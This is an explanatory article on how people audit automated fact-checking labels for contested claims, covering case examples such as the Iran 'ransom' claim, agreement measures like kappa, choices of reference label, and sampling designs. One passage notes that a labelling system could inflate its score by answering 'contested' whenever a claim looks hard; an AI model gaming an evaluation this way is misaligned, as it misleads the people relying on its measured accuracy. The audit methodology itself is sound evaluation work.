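# Human auditing of automated labels on contested factual claims

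## What machine labels on factual claims are and why people check them

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether claims are true. The software, today mostly a language model with access to a search engine, labels each claim as true, false, misleading, or unsupported, or places it on a longer scale. In a human audit, people review a planned set of these labels and judge which are right. An auditor can check a claim about an election count by looking up the count. Contested claims, on which informed people disagree, are harder to audit because there is no agreed answer to look up.

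In August 2016 Donald Trump, then the Republican presidential candidate, said that the Obama administration had given Iran "$400 million in ransom payment cash". Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, gave this claim to a language model that could search Google. (They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded.) The model ran one search about the payment and another about its purpose, then labelled the claim "half-true" on the grounds that the money did go to Iran, but whether it was a ransom depends on how one interprets the term.

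One can object that this label is too kind. PolitiFact, a US organisation that rates political statements on a six-step scale, had rated the claim Mostly False. Carroll (2016), in *Donald Trump's Mostly False claim that $400 million payment to Iran was 'ransom'*, explained that Iran had paid the $400 million for military parts that the United States never delivered after the 1979 revolution, and had been claiming the money back before a tribunal in The Hague since 1981. The payment therefore settled a debt and was not a ransom. One can also object that the label is too harsh. CNN's *Fact-checking Trump's tweets on Obama's payments to Iran* (2019) cites the State Department's admission that it held the cash back for several hours "to retain maximum leverage" and make sure that three American prisoners got out the same day. Money released only once the prisoners are in the air functions as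 a ransom, whoever owned it before. A person can make either objection without denying any fact that the other relies on.

### From claim to label

Most automated checkers follow roughly the same steps. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes them for CheckThat!, a recurring competition in which research groups build fact-checking software for common tasks. The software first finds claims worth checking, then looks for earlier fact-checks of the same claims, since debunked claims tend to come back in new words. It then retrieves evidence, assigns a verdict and writes a justification.

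Systems differ in details that an auditor needs to know. Some split a complex claim into sub-claims before searching, as the pipeline in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) does. In Quelle and Bovet's system, the model wrote its own search queries and received ten results per round for up to three rounds. It saw only titles, links and short extracts. The researchers removed PolitiFact's pages from the results so that the model could not copy the answer, but CNN's fact-check of Trump's later tweets on the same payments still appeared in the results for the ransom claim.

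To reach a verdict, a model reads the collected evidence and picks a label from a fixed list. AVeriTeC, a widely used test collection of real claims from fact-checking organisations, has four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. The winner of the 2025 competition on this collection scored 0.33 out of 1, according to the leaderboard in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). The competition's rules partly explain the low score. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), a correct verdict earned credit only if the retrieved evidence also passed a threshold, and each system had to finish a claim in under a minute on a machine the organisers prescribed. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the largest commercial models would perform.

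In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 AVeriTeC claims and the evidence that human annotators had collected, mixed with irrelevant passages, so the models did not have to search. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family on 156, mainly because the larger one declined to decide far more often. Larger models therefore do not always judge claims better, even when they are given good evidence. The paper also reports that no system in the 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", the labels that a contested claim is most likely to need.

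The justification comes last, and it may not give the actual reason for the label. In the article-writing task at CheckThat! 2026, the organisers give each system the verdict along with the claim and the sources. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry in which the model uses the verdict from the start and writes an article to support it. Even if an auditor finds such an article persuasive, it doesn't show how the label was chosen.

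### The routine of professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers do more than this. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, September 2026) surveys formal methods for fact-checking, which are techniques from logic and program verification whose results a second program can check. It draws on ethnographies and interview studies to describe the fact-checkers' routine in nine stages. The table compares this routine with the automated pipeline.

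| Professional stage | What the fact-checker does | Automated counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Follows public discourse | Claim detection |
| Select | Chooses which claims merit the effort | Ranking by check-worthiness |
| Match | Looks for earlier checks of the claim | Claim matching |
| Construct | Puts the claim into a form that evidence can settle | Largely absent |
| Gather | Collects documents, data and expert opinion | Evidence retrieval |
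| Adjudicate | Weighs the evidence and picks a verdict | Verdict prediction |
| Justify | Publishes the reasons and the sources | Justification |
| Correct | Revises a published verdict | Largely absent |
| Intervene | Acts against the spread of the claim | Outside the pipeline |

Not every newsroom goes through all nine stages or follows this order, and several stages have no stated criterion for when the work is correct. Other studies count the stages differently. *Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2022) lists five.

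The missing "construct" stage matters most for contested claims. Checking "unemployment is falling" requires first deciding which period and which revision of the statistics to use. A fact-checker can defend that decision, but in a pipeline without this stage it happens inside the model and leaves no record.

Human fact-checkers and automated systems also use different evidence. Hrckova and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers at five Central European organisations, who relied on official data, original studies and conversations with experts. They rarely used news media and never used Wikipedia, while automated systems have relied heavily on both. At least one editor reviewed each of their fact-checks before publication, which does not happen with a chatbot's reply.

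### Where the labels appear

The most visible use of machine labels is on the social platform X, where people reply to a post with some version of "@grok is this true?" and Grok, the platform's chatbot, answers in public. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of those that matched their search phrases. The median answer arrived 59 seconds after the question. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link; 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

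For most of these posts, readers had few alternatives to Grok's label. X also has Community Notes, short comments that users write and rate, but only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's final sample displayed one. Software now writes some of these notes too, including about 18% of those rated helpful in early January 2026, according to a count by the news site Indicator.

Wack and Warren cite work by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. This could mean that Grok meets a professional standard or that professionals are an unreliable benchmark for the sort of post people ask about, and the figures alone cannot show which. An earlier version of the same work, *@Grok Is This True?* by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, compared Grok with Perplexity,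 another chatbot that takes requests on X. Among posts that both had rated, one bot answered "true" and the other "false" in 13.6% of cases. In each of those cases, one of them was wrong unless they read the post differently.

Developers and researchers also use these labels out of public view to score what language models write. A program breaks a long answer or a research report into single claims and labels each one as supported or unsupported. CheckThat! 2026 includes a measure of this type for its machine-written articles, which tests whether the cited evidence entails the text attributed to it. An error in these labels moves a system up or down a ranking that people use to choose systems, rather than misleading readers directly.

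In all these settings, the output usually doesn't show which document was decisive or what would have changed the verdict. The basic reason to have people check is that, without that information, confident mistakes look exactly like correct answers, as Kekatos and colleagues point out.

### Four ways to contest a claim

Some disputes, such as the one over "ransom", are about what a word means. In June 2025, Grok answered a question about political violence in the United States and added that attribution was contentious "due to varying definitions of violence". Gizmodo reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, called the answer "objectively false". Counting incidents cannot settle that dispute until someone decides which incidents to include.

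In other disputes the evidence is missing or points both ways. The US government maintained that the talks over the prisoners and the debt were separate and came to a head together by coincidence. Two lawyers who knew the tribunal found this plausible. Carroll concluded that we may never know how intertwined the talks were, and a sharper definition of "ransom" would not help us find out.

People can also weigh the same evidence differently. Nancy Combs, a former legal adviser to the tribunal, gave most weight to the legitimate debt and did not consider the payment a ransom in any sense. Clare Lopez, of a right-leaning think tank, gave most weight to how the money was delivered, which was at night, in an unmarked cargo plane, as pallets of European currency. Carroll consulted five people who study national security and Iran, and only Lopez was willing to call the payment a ransom.

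Readers can also disagree about where a claim falls on the verdict scale. Carroll grants that the claim has "some element of truth", and a reader could accept every sentence of the article and still prefer Half True to Mostly False. Verdicts from different organisations are even harder to compare, because each organisation has its own scale and there is no agreed way to map one onto another. Quelle and Bovet, working with a collection of checks from 454 organisations, sorted 468 different verdicts into four categories by hand and discarded those that did not fit, such as "satire" and "unconfirmed".

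A claim can be contested in several of these ways at once, as the ransom claim is. Separating them is still useful, because a definition that settles a dispute over meaning won't supply a missing document.

### Four ways a label can fail

A label can also be plainly wrong. The system may have misread the claim, used bad evidence, drawn a bad inference from it or chosen the wrong rating on the scale, and it is not always obvious which.

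In 2014, Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman, said that Miller Brewing was no longer a US company and neither was Anheuser-Busch. PolitiFact rated the statement True, but Quelle and Bovet's model labeled it "false", with the explanation that both are still US companies although their ownership has changed. Ryan was answering a question about inversions, deals in which a company moves its legal home abroad, and his point was that the parent companies were overseas. The model therefore misread the claim, but the error could equally be called bad inference, since its explanation included the change of ownership, which is most of what Ryan's point required. The evidence was also poor, because the dated search results ran from 2016 to 2023, after Ryan made the claim. An auditor who records only "wrong" leaves out these possible reasons for the error.

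DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) includes an example of bad evidence, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that drew over 6.8 million views on X during the June 2025 war. A checker that accepts such a video as real footage can reason correctly from it and still produce a false label.

Bad inference means that the verdict does not follow from the evidence, whether or not that evidence is good. Pavlíček and colleagues tested for something close to this by withholding the relevant evidence and leaving only passages written for other claims. Their systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. The researchers do not count every such verdict as an error, since a model may have learned the answer in training, but even then the label is not based on the evidence shown beside it.

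Quelle and Bovet's main scoring rule divides PolitiFact's six-step scale into a true half and a false half, with the line between Half True and Mostly False. A label counts as correct if it is in the same half as PolitiFact's verdict. For example, the model rated a doctored 2020 picture of the presidential limousine doing burnouts at a Florida racetrack False, while PolitiFact rated it Pants on Fire, one step lower. Quelle and Bovet present this label as correct because both ratings are in the false half. They present the ransom label as incorrect, although it is also one step from PolitiFact's verdict, because the two ratings are in different halves. The choice of rule greatly affects measured accuracy. For claims that PolitiFact had rated Half True, GPT-4 with search chose a label in the correct half 67% of the time and the exact label less than 4% of the time.

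### Agreement beyond chance

Reports on labelling usually state how often two labellers agreed, whether both were people or one was a machine. The raw percentage makes them look more consistent than they are when one label is much more common than the others. For example, two labellers might agree on 90 of 100 claims, with each calling 90 of the 100 true. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "true" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and both would say "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance.

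Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the labellers actually filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the example, both labellers call 85 claims true and 5 false, and they disagree on the other 10. A kappa of 0.44 is a fair description because they agree on a third of the 15 claims that at least one of them called false. If each had called half of the claims true, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

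Sets of fact-checked claims are normally lopsided. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of some 116,000 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". If two labellers each randomly marked 8% of such claims true and the rest not true, they would agree about 85% of the time.

In the study's own coding, two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies by the verdict each reply gave: true, false, mixed or declined. They agreed on 84%, a kappa of 0.76. Each of them agreed with a language model doing the same task on 74%, a kappa of 0.60 to 0.61. Where both people had chosen either true or false, they agreed on 99%, so nearly all the disagreement was over when a reply counts as mixed. Because the task was only to identify what Grok had answered, these kappas don't measure whether Grok was right.

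## Deciding what counts as a correct label

To score a machine's label, an auditor needs a reference label to compare it with. For the ransom claim, PolitiFact's rating of Mostly False is one candidate, but another organisation might have chosen a different rating, which would have changed the machine's score. This problem is more serious the more often professional fact-checkers disagree.

### How far professional fact-checkers agree

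*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Fact Checker, the Washington Post's fact-checking column. Only one statement in ten had been checked by both. On those, they agreed fairly well about outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less about statements in the Half True to Mostly False range. Lim suggests this is partly because politicians sometimes word claims ambiguously on purpose.

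Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the same two organisations on false and misleading statements that Donald Trump made as president. They found moderate agreement on how deceptive a statement was and nearly complete agreement on whether it was true. The second result is less impressive because the statements came from the false end of the scale, where Lim had also found good agreement.

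*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison. It covers more than 22,000 articles that the US fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes published between 2016 and 2022. A program matched claims with similar wording and found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked. The two sites gave the same rating to 521 of them (69.6%). The researchers read the other 228 and sorted the disagreements by cause.

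| Cause of the different ratings | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories | 98 | Snopes can rate an item Miscaptioned or Satire, and PolitiFact cannot |
| Different focus | 59 | Congress "gave itself a 21% pay raise": Snopes said False; PolitiFact said Mostly False, because office budgets had gone up |
| Different key fact | 57 | Snopes checked whether five people died in the Capitol riot, PolitiFact whether only one did |
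| Different date | 13 | Snopes rated a claim about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine Unproven; PolitiFact rated it False three days later |
| Contradiction | 1 | See below |

The one contradiction concerned Ben Carson, a Republican politician, who had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

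Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree closely. I would put it more weakly, because the numbers show that only some of the adjustments are safe.

Removing the 57 pairs with different key facts is clearly right, because the claims in each pair were not the same, and it raises agreement to 521 of 692, or 75%. An auditor who has to pick one reference label can't remove the 59 differences of focus in the same way. In the pay-raise case, both organisations knew that salaries had not changed, but they disagreed over whether larger office budgets made the claim partly true.

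Two features of the method also inflate the measured agreement. The researchers read only the pairs with different ratings, so a pair of different claims still counts as an agreement if both were rated false. Both organisations rate most of the claims they check as false, so they would often agree by chance.

The three studies are compatible because they measure different kinds of agreement. Fact-checkers rarely contradict each other outright. They agree well on claims at either end of the rating scale, but much less on which of the middle ratings a claim deserves. The disagreement rate between Snopes and PolitiFact is 30% or 0.1%, depending on what counts as disagreement.

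### The same pattern among language models

*Beyond Benchmarks* (version 1.1, July 2026) reports a similar test on language models. It comes from Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking platform and so stands to gain from doubts about ordinary chatbots, though Lenz has published the verdicts claim by claim so others can recount them. The researchers gave 1,000 recent claims from Lenz's users to five models with web search, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had to rate each claim True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False.

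The models all gave the same label on 37% of the 997 claims with five usable answers. Their labels were at most one step apart on another 40%, and some were two or more steps apart on the remaining 23%. On 34 claims, one model answered True and another answered False.

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of labellers. On an ordered scale, it treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a reversal:

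alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The models reached 0.77. By Krippendorff's own guidance, values from 0.667 to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

Agreement again depended on the position on the scale. When at least three of the five models chose True, all five did so 54% of the time. The figure was 51% for False, 11% for Mostly False, 7% for Mixed and 5% for Mostly True. Part of this gap arises because a middle label has a neighbour on both sides and an end label has only one. The models also use the scale differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 60% of the claims True and 7% Mostly True, while Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research rated 32% True and 28% Mostly True. Some of their disagreement is therefore about the boundary between True and Mostly True rather than about the claims themselves.

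*Beyond Benchmarks* has no human labels, so it cannot show which model was right. It argues that at least one model must be wrong on 63% of the claims, since only one label can be the most correct. That holds for the 34 claims that were labeled both True and False, unless the models read them differently. The argument is much less convincing where the labels are True and Mostly True, and the paper concedes that some claims may reasonably fit more than one category.

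### Whether agreement makes a label correct

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers treat ambiguous matters as settled facts, for example when they rate predictions about future events. If they are right, even a carefully researched published verdict can be a poor reference label, because the claim never had a single correct label.

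In *Revisiting the epistemology of fact-checking* (2015), Michelle Amazeen defended fact-checking on the grounds that different fact-checkers reach consistent verdicts. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, she found this consistency in samples of political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. We would not expect such agreement if each fact-checker were imposing a personal answer on an open question.

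Consistency is evidence that verdicts aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are correct, since people who share an assumption will agree whether or not it is true. Fact-checkers also don't always work separately. PolitiFact's article on DMX, for example, cited the Snopes article. Agreement varies by subject too. Lee and colleagues also describe work by Marietta, Barker and Bowser, in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt. Amazeen's reply is therefore strongest for claims about particular events that left records. The objection remains strong for predictions, claims about causes and much of the middle of the scale, where an auditor should get a second opinion before relying on a single published verdict.

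### Five kinds of reference label

The easiest reference to obtain is one expert's label, usually a verdict that a fact-checking organisation has already published. The verdict comes with reasons and sources that anyone can dispute. But the score then depends on whose verdict the auditor picked. On the 749 matched claims, a machine that copied every Snopes rating would score 100% against Snopes and 69.6% against PolitiFact.

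A majority vote among several labellers protects against one person's mistake, but it hides whether the majority was narrow or unanimous. In the Lenz study, 274 of the 997 claims had a majority of exactly three models out of five, and another 112 had no majority. A larger study of human labellers shows that small panels can also miss a dispute.

Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues' *AMBIFC* (2024) is a collection of more than 10,000 claims made from questions that people had typed into a search engine. Paid annotators read each claim beside a Wikipedia passage and decided whether the passage supported it, refuted it or did neither. Two annotators judged each passage, and three more did so if either of the first two thought it supported or refuted the claim. Glockner and colleagues estimated how often other annotators would have disagreed when the first two both answered "neither". The risk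 was 0.9% over the whole collection but up to 20.9% among passages that annotators had flagged as unclear.

The researchers kept all the annotators' answers as a distribution rather than choosing one correct label. For example, one claim was that recording a conversation is illegal in Illinois, and the passage was about secret recording. No annotator thought the passage supported the claim. Some thought it refuted the claim, since open recording is legal, while others thought it was inconclusive because the claim could refer to either open or secret recording.

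Suppose that three out of five annotators had chosen "refuted" and two "neither". The reference would be 0 for supported, 0.6 for refuted and 0.4 for neither. One simple way to score a machine is to add up the differences between its probabilities and these, and halve the sum:

- a machine that is certain of "refuted" gets (0 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4
- a machine that is certain of "supported" gets (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 1, the worst possible score
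- a machine that answers 60% refuted and 40% neither gets 0, the best

A majority vote would treat the first and third machines as equally right.

Using the distribution of annotators' labels as the reference could treat careless errors as real disagreement. Glockner and colleagues reviewed over 12,000 of the annotation tasks and found that annotators had broken the guidelines in about 3% of them. They also measured agreement on which sentences annotators had marked as evidence. On passages where annotators disagreed about the verdict, alpha was 0.26 among all annotators and 0.57 among those who had reached the same verdict. People with different verdicts were relying on different sentences, which suggests different interpretations more than random error. Still, a distribution reflects how people read a claim, so if most of them misread it, the reference will be wrong too. This approach also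 requires at least five labels per claim.

A separate "contested" label is easier to explain to readers, and it allows a machine's answer to count as correct when a claim has no agreed verdict. But a single label lumps together missing evidence, vague wording and differences in how people weigh the evidence. Labellers also differ in how readily they would use it. Lenz left out an option to abstain because, in early tests, some models abstained on certain claims while others always gave a verdict. A machine could also raise its score by answering "contested" whenever a claim looks hard, so an auditor has to count how often it gives that answer on claims that are not contested.

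The last option is to exclude contested claims. Auditors then score the system only on claims whose labels nobody disputes, which is useful for catching a system that fails on easy cases but gives no information about how it labels contested ones.

An auditor who keeps every labeller's individual answer can decide later whether to use the majority answer, the distribution of answers, or a score that excludes disputed claims. Keeping only the final label rules out the other options, so I would treat individual answers as the minimum record for contested claims.

 

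### The effect of leaving out disputed claims

Exclusion also changes a study's agreement figures, sometimes in a step that is easy to overlook. *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations. Language models convert each organisation's verdict into a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means not enough information. To test the conversion, the researchers had people read the original fact-checks and score the claims themselves. On 204 claims, people and the models agreed 97.5% of the time when the scores were grouped into negative, uncertain and positive.

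That figure depends on several choices. Annotators first discarded any claim they found ambiguous. In the first of two rounds, the researchers also dropped annotations whose scores differed by more than 1, half the length of the scale. The paper gives no agreement figure from before this step, so its effect is unknown, but dropping disputed claims can raise agreement without improving any label. For example, if people and the machine agree on 97% of 80 clear claims and 60% of 20 disputed ones, they agree on about 90% of the 100. Dropping the disputed claims raises the reported figure to 97%.

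Not every filter has this effect. Rothermel and colleagues also removed claims on which their language models disagreed strongly with one another, but this filter removed only three of the 207 claims in the test, and agreement with people was 97.6% without it. The number of categories mattered far more. With seven categories instead of three, agreement on the 204 claims left after filtering was 69.1%. The collection also contains few borderline claims to disagree about, since only 94 of its 25,000 claims have an overall score in the uncertain range.

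AmbiFC gives a better idea of how much exclusion can affect agreement. Glockner and colleagues compared passages that at least one annotator had flagged as unclear with those that nobody had flagged. Among passages with five or more annotations, alpha was 0.55 for the unflagged ones and 0.21 for the flagged ones. A study that kept only the unflagged passages could report the higher figure, but it would have discarded four fifths of the material. An audit should therefore state how many claims it excluded, who excluded them and why, and report agreement with and without them.

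### Factual errors and errors of judgement

Some auditors try to avoid the problem by scoring only matters of fact. Two recent studies of scientific peer review test how well that works. Reviewers' comments are a convenient case because they mix opinions about a paper's worth with claims about its contents, and those claims can be checked against the paper.

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts a comment as a factual error if it makes a claim about a paper that the paper does not support, such as saying that an experiment is missing when it is there. A comment that is wrong about importance, scope or novelty, or that makes an unreasonable request, is an error of judgement. Two of the researchers separately applied these definitions to 178 comments that scientists had already judged incorrect, with "unclear" as a third option.

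The two researchers chose the same label for 140 of 178 comments. Of the other 38, 17 were labelled a factual error by one researcher and a matter of judgement by the other, and 21 were labelled "unclear" by one of them. For factual errors against all other labels, kappa was 0.70. Both researchers found a factual error in 47 comments, and at least one did in 71, so the number of factual errors varies by half depending on how one treats their disagreements. The boundary between factual error and judgement is also partly a convention, because the guidelines tell annotators to choose "judgement" when an expert mainly calls a comment too harsh, even if the expert also mentions what the paper contains.

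*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) found that labels were about as reliable for subjective claims as for objective ones. The researchers split peer reviews into 800 single claims and labelled each as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined, based on the discussion between authors and reviewers. Two language models proposed the labels, and a person decided where the models differed. Two annotators then labelled 300 of the claims by hand. The earlier labels matched the annotators' consensus on 90.5% of the objective claims and 90.1% of the subjective ones. A person had to settle the label slightly more often for objective claims (41.4%) than for subjective ones (38.2%).

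This result is a good reason not to discard subjective claims as impossible to label consistently. It does not show that the boundary between objective and subjective claims is easy to draw. A language model sorted the claims, and frequent errors would make a real difference between the two groups look smaller. The task may also have reduced the difference, because recognizing from a discussion that an author concedes an opinion is about as easy as recognizing that an author concedes a fact.

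The same study shows how much a reference label depends on the evidence behind it. The two models also labelled all 800 claims using only the papers, and a person again decided where they differed. These labels matched the discussion-based ones on only 175 claims. In one set-up, the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini matched the discussion labels on 23% of the claims and the paper labels on 49%. An auditor should therefore decide which evidence counts before anyone assigns a reference label.

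### Sorting a disagreement

A machine's label may differ from the reference label because of an error, an ambiguity in the claim or a difference of scale. The findings of Lee and colleagues suggest an order in which to check for these causes.

1. Check that both labels are about the same claim on the same date. Write out the claim that each side judged, with its numbers, period and speaker. "Five people died" and "only one person died" are different claims, and the auditor should pair them with the right counterparts before going on. If new evidence has overtaken one of the labels, the case calls for a correction, which a later section covers.

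2. Write down how each side reads the claim. If the readings differ, ask whether the wording and the context allow both. If they do, as with Carson's "anyone", the disagreement is an ambiguity. If the context rules one reading out, the side that relied on it made an error. The model that called Paul Ryan's statement about Miller Brewing false made this mistake, because it ignored the question he was answering.

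3. If the readings are the same, list the findings that each side relies on. If the findings match too, the disagreement is a difference of scale. The pay-raise claim belongs here: salaries had not changed, office budgets had grown, and the organisations differed over how much credit that deserved.

4. If the findings differ, go to the evidence that was available on the date of the label. If it settles the matter, one side made an error, and that side may be the reference. If the evidence is missing, or competent people weigh it differently, treat the claim as contested and handle it like an ambiguity.

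Only errors by the machine should count against it in full. The auditor should count differences of scale separately and record how many steps apart the labels are. For an ambiguous claim, the auditor can accept any label that follows from a defensible reading and reject the others. In the Illinois example, "refuted" and "neither" would both pass, and "supported" would fail.

The audit of the ransom claim stops at the second step because the correct label depends on which ordinary sense of "ransom" is used. An auditor would therefore record an ambiguity, whereas Quelle and Bovet recorded an error under their scoring rule.

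A determined person can find a second reading for almost any claim, so two auditors should sort the disagreements separately, and a reading should count as defensible only if both accept it. Even with written definitions, Song and her colleagues' two annotators differed on about one comment in five, so an audit should report the number of errors as a range, from the number both auditors found to the number at least one found.

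## Choosing which labels to check and how many

A system can label thousands of claims in the time an auditor needs for one, so an audit usually covers only a sample. How the auditor draws that sample determines what the result means. The same system can show an error rate of 4%, 8% or 30% depending on which labels the auditor checks, even if the auditor makes no mistakes.

| Sample | How the auditor draws it | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
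|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every label has the same chance of selection | How often the system is wrong overall | How it does on rare labels and topics, since few of them turn up |
| Stratified | Sort the labels into groups, then draw at random within each | The error rate in each group, and the overall rate once each group counts by its true size | Differences inside a group |
| Disagreement-triggered | Take only labels that a second model or a person disputes | Which side is usually right in a dispute, and which labels to repair | How many errors hide among the undisputed labels |

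### Random samples

If auditors find 30 errors in a random sample of 300 labels, the estimated error rate is 10%. Another random 300 would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error for this is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) = 0.034

If 30 of 300 checked labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, plus or minus 3.4 points. The total number of labels hardly matters unless the sample is a sizeable part of it, so 300 checks give about the same precision for a million labels as for ten thousand. Narrower margins require many more checks. At an error rate of 10%, a margin of 2 points takes about 860 checks and a margin of 1 point about 3,460. The standard margin-of-error formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If 300 checks turn up no errors, it gives a margin of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about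 1% (a common rule of thumb for this upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size).

Claims from the same text tend to be right or wrong together, for instance because the system confused two people with the same name. Ten claims from each of 30 answers therefore provide less information than one claim from each of 300. With a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer, the 300 checks are equivalent to about 107 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.4 to 5.7 points. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by drawing at most one claim from any response.

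The auditor also has to decide what the sample should represent. A random sample of a chatbot's public replies estimates the share of replies that are wrong. But a few replies may attract most of the readers, so an auditor who wants to know how often readers see a wrong one should sample replies in proportion to their views.

### Splitting the sample by disagreement

Most checks in a random sample go to labels that nobody would question. A second model can help auditors choose which labels to check. Suppose a system has labelled 10,000 claims and a second model disagrees with 1,500 of the labels. Auditors check 150 of those 1,500 labels and 150 of the other 8,500.

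| Group | Labels | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 1,500 | 150 | 45 (30%) | 450 |
| Undisputed | 8,500 | 150 | 6 (4%) | 340 |
| Both | 10,000 | 300 | | 790 (7.9%) |

The overall error rate is 7.9%. Pooling the two samples would give 51 errors in 300 checks, or 17%, which is too high because disputed labels make up half of the checks but only 15% of all labels.

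Auditors who want to repair labels should begin with the disputed ones, where they will find about 30 errors per hundred checks, compared with 4 among undisputed labels. But even a perfect check of all 1,500 disputed labels would miss 340 of the 790 errors, or 43%, because the undisputed group is so much larger that it contains many errors even at a low error rate.

The 43% is a rough estimate because it depends on only six errors. Six errors in 150 checks are compatible with a true rate from about 1.8% to 8.5%, or roughly 160 to 720 missed errors. An auditor who mainly wants the overall rate should therefore check more of the undisputed labels. With the error rates above, the best division of 300 checks is about 88 disputed and 212 undisputed, which gives a margin of 2.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the equal split and 3.1 for a simple random sample. This gain is modest, and the main benefit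 of stratifying is a separate error rate for each group.

### Audits that check only the disputes

Several well-known audits have looked only at disagreements. An early one appeared in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SAFE, a program that splits a long answer into single facts and checks each through Google searches. SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76.

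This is good evidence that SAFE was more accurate than those crowd workers. Where the two agreed, they were both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements could show which was more accurate. The margin of error on 76 out of 100 is about 8 percentage points, too small to change the result.

The audit left SAFE's overall accuracy unknown because nobody checked the facts on which SAFE and the crowd workers agreed. If all of those labels were right, SAFE was right on about 93% of the facts (the 72% where they agreed, plus 76% of the remaining 28%). If a tenth of them were wrong, SAFE was right on 86%, and if a fifth were wrong, 79%. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which repetitive search extracts led SAFE to wrongly accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. A crowd worker who relied on the same extracts could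 have made the same mistake, and nobody would have reviewed the label.

*DeepFact* (2026) has the same limitation, although its experts judged the claims blind. The researchers compared their checker with 200 existing labels from ExpertQA, a collection of claims and expert judgements, and found 90 disagreements. They set aside 14 because the sentences made no checkable claim, then had experts judge 30 of the rest. The experts sided with the checker in 28 cases. With so few cases, its true success rate in such disputes could be from about 79% to 98%. The researchers applied the same ratio to the remaining disputes, which is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many of the 110 labels that matched the checker's were correct. The experts could also use language models while judging, so they may have shared some of the checker's errors.

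*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these audits, looked for bad labels in the test collections used to score fact-checking models. Each item pairs a statement with a document, and the label indicates whether the document supports the statement. The researchers ran four language models on 1,749 items from 14 collections, and at least one model disputed the existing label on 40% of the items. Three more automated judges then examined the disputing model's reasoning for completeness, logic and soundness, and people reviewed an item only if all three judges approved.

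This left 344 of the 1,749 items, just under 20%. Two of the researchers judged each item, at about four minutes apiece. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous items, and the model was at fault in the other 68 cases. The wrong labels make up 6.7% of all items (the paper also gives 6.6%), and the ambiguous items make up 9.1%.

Both percentages are minimums. No person looked at the other 1,405 items, and every 1% of wrong labels among them would add 14 to the 117 already found. Seo and colleagues point out that the figures also don't describe the original collections, because they had already removed statements that looked unverifiable and balanced the labels. The design worked well for their purpose of finding and repairing bad items without checking every item by hand. It also found more ambiguous items than wrong labels, so an auditor who samples disputes should expect many contested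 claims.

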